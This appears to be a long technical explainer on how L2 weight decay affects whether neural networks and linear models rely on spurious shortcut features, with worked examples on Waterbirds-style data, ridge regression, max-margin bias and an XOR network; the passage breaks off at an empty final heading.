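# When weight decay removes a shortcut from a neural network and when it keeps it

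## Shortcuts, weight decay and the norm of a solution

When a neural network learns to classify pictures, the labels in its training set often correlate with things that don't determine them. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs stand in front of water, while most of the landbirds stand in front of woods or fields. The bird itself (its shape, bill and plumage) is the *core feature*, because it determines the label both in training and afterwards. The background is a *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, which is a part of the input that correlates with the label in training but may not do so later. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset around this pattern in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

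Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups of photographs. The shortcut agrees with the label in the *majority groups*, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and disagrees with it in the other two, the *minority groups*. If 950 of 1,000 photographs are in the majority groups, a network that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% but get every minority photograph wrong. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, would be zero.

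Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), adjusts the network to make the average loss over the training examples small, regardless of whether the network uses the bird or the background to do so. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out that networks rely on the background even when the animal's shape is enough to determine the label, whereas the usual explanations assume that the core feature predicts the label imperfectly or is harder to learn. The size of the weights each solution needs can be one factor in which feature the network uses, and weight decay directly penalizes that size.

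### The penalty and its gradient step

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Write w for the whole list of them, L(w) for the average training loss, and ‖w‖ for the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An *L2 penalty* of strength λ changes the quantity that training minimises to

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

(Some papers leave out the half, which doubles the effect of a given λ.) Gradient descent takes small steps against the slope of this sum. The slope of the penalty is λw, so with a step size η each update is

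w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The right-hand form explains the name "weight decay", because each step multiplies all the weights by a factor slightly below 1 and then adds the gradient update from the training loss. A weight that does not affect the training loss decays exponentially, halving about every 69,000 steps when η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. Training settles where the decay and the gradient update cancel, at λw = −∇L(w), so a weight can stay large only if making it slightly larger would still reduce the training loss.

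Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, a version of Adam with *decoupled weight decay*, which keeps the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by the same factor at each step.

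### Many fits, different costs

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) shows which fit weight decay leads to in a linear model. Each example fixes one combination of the weights. The combinations that no example fixes can take any value without changing the training error, so the perfect fits form a flat-bottomed valley. The training error has no gradient along these free directions, so weight decay of strength λ shrinks that part of the weight vector as e^(−λt), leaving the point in the valley with the smallest norm. This holds however small λ is, given enough time. In a network with hidden layers, the valley is curved and there may be several of them. A small decay then leads to the smallest-norm point of whichever valley training has reached. Krogh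 and Hertz could not prove that this point is the best one, and appealed to Ockham's razor instead.

The *minimum norm* of a solution is the smallest weight norm with which it fits the training data. Here, fitting the data means having a margin of at least 1 on every training example. The *margin* is the label (+1 or −1) times the model's output, so it is positive when the model classifies the example correctly.

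In a simplified version of the bird example, each photograph has two numerical features. The core feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The background feature is +3 for water and −3 for land, with larger values because backgrounds fill most of the picture. The model's output is a weighted sum of the two features.

- With the core feature alone, a weight of 1 is enough. The squared norm is 1.
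- If all 1,000 photographs belonged to the majority, the background alone would do it with a weight of 1/3, at a squared norm of 1/9. The cheapest fit of all would be 0.1 on the bird and 0.3 on the background.
- Add a single exception of each kind and this collapses. Any weight on the background that raises the majority's margins lowers the minority's by the same amount, and the cheapest fit is now the core feature alone.

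Nagarajan and colleagues start from this same four-point arrangement, because it makes the shortcut look so easy to ignore.

A large network, though, can fit the exceptions by *memorisation*. Each photograph contains accidental detail of its own, and a network with enough weights can use that detail to correct its answer on one photograph without changing its answer on any other. Suppose each exception carries noise of length 10 that no other photograph shares. The background solution gives an exception a margin of −1. A weight of 0.2 along its noise raises the margin to +1 and adds 0.04 to the squared norm. With k exceptions, the background solution plus memorisation has a squared norm of 1/9 + 0.04k, compared with 1 for the core feature. The shortcut therefore has the smaller norm up to 22 exceptions, and the core feature has it from 23 on. At 50 exceptions, the squared norm is 2.11 for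 the shortcut and 1 for the core feature.

The solution with the smallest norm combines the two, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller norm on its own. With 50 exceptions, and if the model memorises only the exceptions, the bird supplies about 0.68 of the output on a majority photograph and the background 0.32, so the model still classifies a new waterbird on land correctly. With 10 exceptions the shares roughly swap, and the model misclassifies that bird. Weight decay that "removes" a shortcut therefore often leaves it in the network, outweighed by the intended feature.

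There is no general rule about whether a shortcut solution has a larger or smaller norm than a solution that doesn't use the shortcut. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, build a theory on the assumption that shortcut solutions have the larger norm. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, prove that shortcut solutions have the smaller norm in a family of linear problems.

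### Why a weak penalty leads to the largest margin

The *max-margin classifier* is the classifier of smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its name comes from the fact that, when rescaled to norm 1, it maximizes the smallest margin. Doubling the weights of a linear model doubles all its margins, so margins can be compared only between weight vectors of the same norm. If a weight vector of norm 1 has a smallest margin of γ, dividing it by γ gives a smallest margin of exactly 1 and a norm of 1/γ, so minimizing the norm is equivalent to maximizing γ.

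The usual loss for two-class problems is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m, which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. Training data are *separable* if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Scaling up such weights always lowers the loss, so without a penalty no finite weights minimize it. With a penalty, a finite solution exists, and its norm grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the solution's direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier in the same limit.

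The core of the proof compares two classifiers of norm 1 whose smallest margins are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ the larger. Scale both up by a factor t. Over n examples, the first has a total loss of at most n·e^(−t·m₁), while the second has a total loss of at least roughly e^(−t·m₂) from its worst example alone. Once t exceeds ln(n)/(m₁ − m₂), the first has the lower loss. With 1,000 examples and margins of 0.5 and 0.4, this threshold is a norm of about 69. A vanishing λ lets t grow past any such threshold, so the smallest margin determines which classifier has the lower loss. The argument requires the loss to fall fast enough as the margin grows, and Rosset and colleagues note that polynomial losses do not guarantee the result.

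Gradient descent converges to the same direction even without a penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that on separable data with the logistic loss, the weights of a linear model grow like log t after t steps while their direction turns towards the max-margin classifier. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient, and the max-margin classifier is a combination of just those examples. The distance to the limit shrinks only like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it, and a training run of ordinary length may stop well short. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) extends the link between unpenalised and penalised training to a wider class of losses. It shows that the unpenalised path converges to a direction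 exactly when the penalised solutions do, and that the direction is the same. Regression with a squared loss is simpler, because perfect fits with finite weights exist and a vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest norm.

The theoretical results are weaker for deep networks. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the vanishing-penalty result to networks of any depth, provided that scaling all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. However, the theorem concerns the global minimum of the penalised loss, which training may never find. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) explains that theory about the path of training shows only convergence to points that satisfy the local conditions for a maximum margin, under a norm that depends on the optimiser. For Adam, this norm is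 the size of the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares, while AdamW's decay limits the size of each weight separately. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals, shrinking the weights just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged, so a smaller total norm need not mean a different solution.

### Two questions about one penalty

"Does weight decay remove the shortcut?" runs together two questions that can have opposite answers.

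1. With λ near 0, the model fits the training data perfectly either way. Which of the two perfect fits has the smaller norm?
2. With λ large enough to prevent a perfect fit, the model has to get something wrong, or at least fit it badly. Which feature does it keep?

Both questions apply to every case that follows. Krogh and Hertz separated the corresponding effects in 1991. An arbitrarily small decay selects the smallest of the perfect fits, while a larger decay of the right size also stops the model from fitting noise in the labels. The max-margin result applies only to the first question. Soudry and colleagues note in a footnote that, at any fixed λ above 0, the penalised solution is generally not a max-margin solution.

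In the bird example, with its 50 exceptions, weak and strong penalties favour different features. Under a weak penalty, the solution that uses the core feature is preferred because its squared norm is 1, against 2.11 for the shortcut. When λ is very large, the weights and all the margins stay close to zero, where the logistic loss has a slope of about −1/2 on every example. Putting that slope into the resting condition λw = −∇L(w) makes each weight approximately 1/(2λ) times the average, over the training set, of the label times the feature. This average is 1 for the bird and 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the background. The background now has both the larger weight and the larger values, so a waterbird on land gets an output proportional to 1 − 3 × 2.7 = −7.1 and is misclassified. This happens even to the exceptions in the training set, because the noise of one photograph makes up only a thousandth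 of the average, so memorising it adds back only about 0.1.

Norm cost has not stopped mattering here, but the terms of the comparison have changed. A strong penalty rewards whatever lowers the *average* loss most for a small weight, and a strong, common shortcut does that very well. The 50 exceptions could veto the background when the model had to fit every photograph; once it may leave some out, they count for 5% of the loss. Sagawa and colleagues gave the same account of ERM in their 2019 paper: if no model can fit everything, training on the average loss gives up the rare group. (There is also a limit beyond which the question lapses, since in a network with several layers a large enough λ makes all-zero weights the best solution.)

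The training objective therefore affects the solution under a strong penalty, but not under a vanishing penalty on separable data. *Reweighting* multiplies the loss of rare groups so that all groups count equally. In the strong-penalty calculation, this sets the background's average to 3 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, leaving only the bird. Under a vanishing penalty, reweighted and ordinary training end at the same max-margin classifier, as Sagawa and colleagues note in their 2020 analysis of linear models. Once the margins are large, multiplying an example's loss by a constant is equivalent to shifting its margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as the weights keep growing.

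## Ridge regression with a core feature and a correlated spurious one

*Ridge regression* is linear regression with an L2 penalty. It is the simplest setting in which a penalty changes how much a model relies on a shortcut, and with two features there is an exact formula for that reliance. The model gives the shortcut zero weight when there is no penalty, but any penalty, however small, makes that weight nonzero.

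### Two features

Let x be the core feature and s the spurious one. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is c, and the label y equals x. If both features only take the values +1 and −1, then c = 0.9 means that the shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of examples, as the background did in the bird example. The model predicts ax + bs, and training minimises

E[(y − ax − bs)²] + λ(a² + b²)

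where E is an average over unlimited data. At the minimum the slopes in a and b are zero, which gives two equations:

(1 + λ)a + cb = 1

ca + (1 + λ)b = c

Their solution is

a = (1 + λ − c²) / ((1 + λ)² − c²)

b = λc / ((1 + λ)² − c²)

The weight on the shortcut, b, is zero at λ = 0. It rises to a peak at λ = √(1 − c²), where a is exactly 1/2, and then falls roughly like c/λ. The ratio b/a = λc/(1 − c² + λ) never turns back, though. It climbs steadily from 0 towards c. For c = 0.9:

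| λ | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | b/a | Error with the shortcut intact | Error with s independent of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.436 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.63 | 0.066 | 0.348 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.154 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 | 0.720 | 0.843 |

At λ = 0.1, the model predicts almost perfectly on data like its training data, but its squared error is more than eight times larger when the correlation breaks.

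Even a tiny penalty puts some weight on the spurious feature. The perfect fit has a = 1 and b = 0. Raising b by a small amount δ and lowering a by cδ increases the squared error by (1 − c²)δ², but it reduces the squared norm by about 2cδ, because the sum of squares is smaller when the weight is spread across two correlated inputs. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the error rises by 0.000019 and the squared norm falls by 0.018. The rise in error is proportional to δ², while the fall in the squared norm is roughly proportional to δ, so for any λ above zero, a small enough δ lowers the total loss.

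The sum and difference of the two features, scaled to (x + s)/√2 and (x − s)/√2, have variances 1.9 and 0.1. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient along a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ). At λ = 0.1, the sum keeps 95% of its coefficient, while the difference, the only direction that distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut, keeps 50%. The core weight is the average of the two factors, 0.725, and the shortcut weight is half the gap between them, 0.225.

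With this much data, the core feature is the only perfect fit, so the model relies on it alone as the penalty vanishes. A nonzero penalty makes the model use the shortcut too, because it trades some accuracy for a smaller norm. The benefit of this trade grows with the size of the shortcut. If s is three times as large, like the backgrounds in the bird example, it contributes more to the output than the core feature does once λ exceeds about 0.24, and the model then gets the sign wrong on every minority example. For very large λ, the two features contribute in the same proportions as they did under the logistic loss.

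### Many features and limited data

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, work out what happens with many core and spurious inputs, noisy labels and a limited number of examples. Their illustration is a photograph of a boat against a blue background. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they swap the boat for an unrelated object, such as a truck, and check how far the output still follows the original label:

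C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y)

Here f is the trained model and x̃ is the new core feature, drawn independently of everything else. A model that ignores the background has C = 0. In the two-feature example, C is c times b. C also gives a lower bound on the error on data without the correlation. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on that data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.27 for C = 0.5.

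With no penalty and more examples than inputs, the fitted weights equal the true weights plus a term that comes only from label noise. That noise has nothing to do with the background, so C averages to zero. With a penalty, and with the numbers of examples and inputs both large, C comes close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps only the spurious inputs. The number τ is an effective penalty that solves 1 − λ/τ = tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ)/n for n examples. With unlimited data τ equals λ, and with less data it is larger. At the size of Bombari and Mondelli's synthetic experiments, 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, τ is at most 1.67λ. For one core and one spurious input, the formula reduces to the two-feature result with τ in place of λ.

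How quickly C rises depends on two properties of the data. One is the *Schur complement*, Σₛₛ − ΣₛₓΣₓₓ⁻¹Σₓₛ, where x and s index the core and spurious blocks of Σ. For Gaussian data, it is the covariance of the background given the object. In the two-feature example, it is 1 − c² = 0.19. When it is small, the object nearly determines the background, and a penalty can shift weight to the background with little loss of accuracy.

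The other is the largest eigenvalue of the background's own covariance. Bombari and Mondelli treat it as a measure of simplicity, since a simple background, such as plain blue, varies strongly in only a few directions. Their bound on C is τ times a factor that increases with this eigenvalue and decreases with the Schur complement's smallest eigenvalue. In the two-feature example the bound is τc²/(1 − c²), or about 4.3τ, and its slope equals the initial slope of C. In their test on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, evening out the variance of the backgrounds across directions reduced C at a fixed penalty.

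C eventually falls again, because it can't exceed the square of Σ's largest eigenvalue divided by τ. In the experiments, it rose until λ was about 1 on Gaussian data and about 10 on a set of coloured handwritten zeros and ones. During the later fall, the whole output shrinks towards zero, but the shortcut isn't removed. In the two-feature table, b/a keeps rising while b falls. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output gains nothing from this shrinkage.

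### Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data

In the noiseless example, λ = 0 has the lowest error everywhere, so there is no reason to choose a positive λ. Real labels are noisy and data are limited, so some penalty usually helps. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the core inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and examples sufficiently outnumber inputs, the λ with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing with λ. Someone who tunes λ on held-out data with the correlation intact will therefore get a model that uses the background. That is the right choice for such data, because the background helps predict the label.

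Setting λ to zero does not fully solve the problem either. When a shortcut breaks, the distribution of the inputs changes but the way the label depends on them does not, which is called *covariate shift*. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that when examples outnumber inputs, the best penalty under covariate shift is still positive, though they describe the best penalty as typically smaller under a shift than without one. Eliminating reliance on the shortcut therefore does not guarantee the lowest error after the shift, because a model with C = 0 can still lose accuracy by fitting noise.

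Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion using a different measure in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They compare the error gap between two groups under one shared ridge model with the gap under a separate model for each group. The shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation, and they observe that an intermediate penalty may avoid this.

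### Over-parameterization as a hidden penalty

Bombari and Mondelli's result for λ = 0 does not hold for neural networks. When they trained a wide two-layer network on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, C stayed well above zero with almost no weight decay.

They explain this with a *random features* model, a network whose p hidden units have fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. If p grows faster than the number of examples, this model gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with the penalty

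λ̃ = (D/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (D/(pμ₁²))λ

where D is the number of inputs, and μ₁² and μ̃² are the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts of the hidden units' response. The first term remains when λ = 0.

Memorisation acts as a ridge penalty here. The nonlinear parts of the hidden responses are almost unrelated across training examples, so each example gets a direction nearly its own, which the model can use to fit whatever the linear part leaves over. In the equations, this adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of similarities between training examples, just as a ridge penalty would. These directions have a negligible effect on a new input, so the model behaves there like a linear model trained with a ridge penalty. The smallest-norm perfect fit can therefore rely on the shortcut, although nothing in the same data would make an ordinary linear regression do so.

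The size of the effect depends on the response curve. With 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, the common tanh curve gives a hidden penalty of about 0.05, and C is clearly positive at λ = 0. A nearly linear curve gives about 0.005, and C is close to zero.

### Exempting known causes from the penalty

Ordinary weight decay applies the same penalty to core and spurious weights. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) ask whether it helps to know some of the core features in advance. They divide the inputs of a linear model into known causes of the label, unknown causes and shortcuts. A feature extractor outputs the unknown causes and shortcuts mixed together, and they apply the L2 penalty only to the weights on these mixed features.

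The synthetic label is y = 4k₁ − 0.5k₂ + u₁ + 2u₂, with known causes k and unknown causes u. The first shortcut, s = 1.5k₁ − 0.5k₂, contains only known causes. The model can get the same information from k without any penalty, so weight on s adds a penalty without improving the fit, and every method tested removed it.

The second shortcut was s = −0.5k₂ + u₁ + 2u₂, so the label equals 4k₁ + s, and a single weight on the shortcut can now replace both unknown causes. After scaling all inputs to variance 1, as Hong and colleagues did, the squared norm is 5.25 for the shortcut and 5 for the unknown causes. In the smallest-norm combination, the shortcut replaces 49% of the unknown causes' contribution to the label. An *L1 penalty*, which adds up absolute weights instead of squares, is 2.29 for the shortcut and 3 for the unknown causes, so minimizing it replaces their whole contribution with the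 shortcut. In their training runs, L2 likewise split the weight between the two, and L1 moved all of it to the shortcut.

In another experiment they mixed known and unknown causes into the shortcut and gradually raised the unknown share. The shortcut was random at test time. The squared test errors were:

| Correlation of shortcut and unknown cause in training | No penalty | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
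| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| 0.06 | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.000 |
| 0.24 | 0.437 | 1.019 | 0.000 |
| 0.33 | 0.332 | 1.318 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 0.240 |

The training error was practically zero throughout, so the penalty determined which perfect fit was learned. L2 went from nearly ideal to worse than no penalty at a correlation of only about 0.15. L1 kept working at higher correlations because a shortcut that carries little information about the unknown cause would need a large weight to replace that cause. L1 then leaves the shortcut's weight at zero, whereas L2 always puts a little weight on both.

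One method, a version of L2 that penalises each weight in inverse proportion to the feature's causal effect, succeeded in every synthetic test. But Hong and colleagues set those effects by hand, at 1 for the causes and 0.001 for the shortcut, so the shortcut's penalty was 1,000 times heavier because they already knew which feature it was.

Their theory is less reliable than these experiments. According to one proposition, L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but the two-feature example is a counterexample if x is an unknown cause. The proof shows that the coefficients shrink along rotated directions, like the sum and difference above, which doesn't imply that each original weight shrinks. A second proposition gives conditions for completely removing a shortcut s = δₖk + δᵤu when the true weights are βₖ and βᵤ. The inequality printed for L2 doesn't match the derivation, which leads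 to δₖβₖ + δᵤβᵤ = 0 when all three weights have equal penalties. If k and u are uncorrelated and have equal variance, s is then uncorrelated with the label, so it isn't a shortcut.

On real data the outcome varied with how much the known causes could supply:

- On Colored-MNIST, where colour matched the digit class in training and was reversed at test time, raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The known features came from a model trained on data with random colours, which is a considerable head start.
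- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words served as the shortcut for "contradiction", strengths above 0.01 reduced the shortcut but also hurt accuracy.
- For lengths of stay in intensive care, they generated ten shortcuts from the answer itself, and the penalties had difficulty removing them.

On the two classification datasets, every version of the penalty except the one that used causal effects also pushed the weights of the unknown causes towards zero. The main drawback of a strong penalty in their results is that it suppresses unknown causes as well as shortcuts, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

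### What squared loss and linearity leave out

Squared loss depends on the shortcut only through averages, so fifty exceptions in 1,000 affect the fit only by lowering c from 1 to 0.9. Squared loss also penalises a prediction of 3 for a label of 1 as much as a prediction of −1, so majority examples keep affecting the weights even after the model classifies them confidently. Under the logistic loss, such examples soon have almost no effect.

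The example's linearity may be its bigger limitation. It supplies both features as inputs, each with a single weight, while a network has to learn its features. In *XOR*, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. No linear model can use this simple core feature, because neither input alone is informative about the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that a spurious feature competes with this core feature during training and eventually suppresses it, and that the spurious feature dominates when its correlation is as strong as possible. Ridge regression with c = 1 and a vanishing penalty would instead split the weight evenly between the two features.

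Trained networks can also respond to weight decay in the opposite way from the two-feature model. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks to mark the irrelevant parts of training images. For four of them, accuracy depended on weight decay but not on the share of images that had masks, which suggests that weight decay was responsible for much of the reduction in reliance on the shortcut. In the two-feature regression, the unpenalised fit already ignores the shortcut, so a weak penalty has no reliance to reduce.

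## Small classification problems where weak decay removes the shortcut

When a linear model classifies examples instead of predicting a number, the fit that ignores the shortcut still has the smallest weight-decay penalty. But training without weight decay approaches that fit extremely slowly, so after an ordinary length of training, the model still relies on the shortcut. Weak weight decay can reduce that reliance.

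### The four-point problem

Nagarajan and colleagues study this in a dataset with four distinct points. The core input equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut input equals By with probability p and −By otherwise, so B is the size of the shortcut and p is the majority's share of the data. A linear model with core weight a and shortcut weight b has a margin of a + Bb on majority examples and a − Bb on minority examples. As in the bird example without memorisation, the fit with the smallest weights uses the core feature alone, so the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight for any p below 1.

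For gradient descent they solve the case B = 1 exactly, using the exponential loss e^(−m), which is close to the logistic loss at large margins m. With very small steps and weights that start at zero,

a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)

a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At the start every example has the same loss, so the average update pushes b up in proportion to 2p − 1. The minority examples soon have larger losses than the majority and push back, but by then all the gradients are small. The shortcut weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95, and it never comes down again. The core weight keeps growing like ln t, so the ratio b/a falls only because the core weight outgrows the shortcut weight. For p = 0.95 the ratio is 0.84 at t = 1, 0.37 at t = 100, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. At a learning rate of 0.001,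 which Nagarajan and colleagues use in their simulation of this problem, t = 1,000 means a million steps.

Their bound for t of at least 1 is

ln((1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)) / ln(1 + 3t) ≤ b/a ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(1 + 2t)

Both sides are zero at p = ½ and grow with p. They prove a similar bound, again with a rate of 1/ln t, for core features with many dimensions, provided that the core inputs have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. They call this effect *statistical skew*, because it comes from how many examples each group has and not from where the examples lie. (A second effect, geometric skew, can make even the max-margin classifier use the shortcut.)

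One set of experiments duplicated images to look for statistical skew in neural networks. Duplicates change the average loss but not the max-margin classifier, because they add no new constraint on the margins. The first task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. In the control set, each of 30,000 images appeared twice, once with an extra image channel that agreed with the label and once with a channel that disagreed. The skewed set added copies of the images whose channel agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. The second task used CIFAR-10 with coloured lines as the shortcut, and duplication turned 5,000 distinct images into 50,000 in the control set and 455,000 in the skewed one.

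In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy than the control network when the shortcut changed size or stopped agreeing with the label. But on CIFAR-10 even the control network was not completely robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes, specific to how neural networks learn. They also trained a linear classifier on a table of people's habits and obesity levels, with duplicates making up a majority of 75% or 85%. The shortcut's share of the weights again fell very slowly.

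They suggest weight decay as a remedy, arguing that it exponentially speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution and does not require knowing which examples belong to the minority. Their experiments vary the duplication, not the decay, but the four-point problem is simple enough to work out what decay does.

### Adding the penalty

With an L2 penalty and B = 1, training minimises

p·e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b)) + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

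Setting the slopes in a and b to zero gives

λa = p·e^(−(a+b)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b))

λb = p·e^(−(a+b)) − (1 − p)·e^(−(a−b))

Dividing the second equation by the first cancels both λ and e^(−a):

b/a = (p·e^(−b) − (1 − p)·e^b) / (p·e^(−b) + (1 − p)·e^b) = tanh(½ ln(p/(1 − p)) − b)

Tanh is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1. Under very strong decay, b is close to 0 and the ratio is close to 2p − 1, or 0.9 for p = 0.95. As λ falls, b rises towards the same ceiling of 1.47 as in unpenalised training, so the argument of tanh and the ratio both approach 0. The table gives the solution for p = 0.95, and its last column shows the result for a shortcut twice as large.

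| λ | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | b/a | Minority margin, B = 1 | Minority margin, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.35 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | 2.98 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| 0.0001 | 6.52 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 5.25 | 5.09 |

Weak decay shrinks the shortcut weight here only relative to the core weight. The shortcut weight is more than three times as large at λ = 0.0001 as at λ = 1, but the core weight is fourteen times as large. In ridge regression, the shortcut weight itself goes to zero as the penalty vanishes, because squared loss, unlike exponential or logistic loss, is minimized at a finite output.

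Weight decay also saves little time, if any, in this example. Near the penalised solution, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially, but the slowest part shrinks at a rate of λ(1 + a − b), which is 0.023 at λ = 0.008, so covering most of the distance takes until around t = 100. Unpenalised gradient descent reaches the same ratio of 0.37 at about t = 110. With decay, training converges exponentially to a nearer target than the max-margin classifier, and getting closer to the max-margin classifier requires a smaller λ and more time.

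Nagarajan and colleagues also propose showing the minority examples more often when the groups are known. In the four-point problem, this removes the shortcut completely if both groups are shown equally often. With p = ½, the logarithm in the formula is zero, and the only solution to b/a = tanh(−b) is b = 0, whatever the penalty.

For a shortcut of size B, the same steps give b/a = B·tanh(½ ln(p/(1 − p)) − Bb). The shortcut contributes Bb to the output where the core contributes a, so what decides the minority's classification is

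Bb/a = B²·tanh(½ ln(p/(1 − p)) − Bb)

With B = 2 and very strong decay, the ratio is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and the model misclassifies every minority example, as it did in the bird example. The ratio drops to 1 when tanh equals ¼, at λ ≈ 0.11, where both contributions are 1.22. With weaker decay, the model classifies the minority correctly. With B = 1, the ratio never exceeds 0.9, so no amount of decay causes a mistake. For p = 0.95, the threshold is B = 1.05, so strong decay can make the shortcut determine the prediction even when it is only slightly larger than the core feature.

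### A core feature that the network has to build

So far the core feature has been a single input. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar replace it with the XOR of two inputs x₁ and x₂, so that the label is +1 if they differ in sign and −1 if they match. A third input x₃ is the shortcut and equals the label with probability p. (Their data also contain random inputs, which don't matter for the norm calculation below.)

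The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes max(0, w·x), where w is its vector of input weights, and the network's output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by an output weight v. An L2 penalty on both layers adds (λ/2)(v² + ‖w‖²) per unit. Scaling v up and w down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so the penalty on a unit is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals λ|v|‖w‖. The penalty on the whole network is then λ times the sum of the products |v|‖w‖. Because this sum is linear in the products, it acts on units much as an L1 penalty acts on weights. It tends to select the units that can fit the data with the smallest norm, whereas ridge regression would spread weight over all of them.

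The shortcut alone needs two units, max(0, x₃) − max(0, −x₃), each with a product of 1. Its cost is 2 for a margin of 1 on the majority. XOR needs four:

½[max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)]

Each of the four hidden units has input weights of norm √2 and an output weight of size ½, so the products of the two sum to 4 × √2/2 = 2√2, or about 2.83. If the training set contained only majority examples, training would favor the shortcut at any strength of decay.

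If instead all eight combinations of the three inputs occur, however rare some of them are, at least one minimum-norm fit ignores the shortcut. Flipping the sign of x₃ turns each majority example into a minority example with the same label, so it maps the eight points onto themselves. Flipping the sign of every weight on x₃ in any minimum-norm fit therefore gives a second network that fits the data equally well with the same norm. The average of the two networks also fits equally well with the same norm, and it gives the same output for x₃ = +1 and x₃ = −1.

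A direct count of the cost gives a stronger result. Add up a network's margins on the eight points. A unit with input weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) contributes

2v·[max(|w₁ − w₂|, |w₃|) − max(|w₁ + w₂|, |w₃|)]

which is at most 2√2·|v|‖w‖ in size. Eight margins of at least 1 therefore require a total cost of at least 8/(2√2) = 2√2. The four-unit XOR network has exactly this cost. A unit reaches the limit only if w₃ = 0, so *every* minimum-norm fit ignores the shortcut. As λ approaches zero, the best network gives the shortcut a vanishing share of its output, just as in the linear problem.

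### Strong decay in the XOR problem

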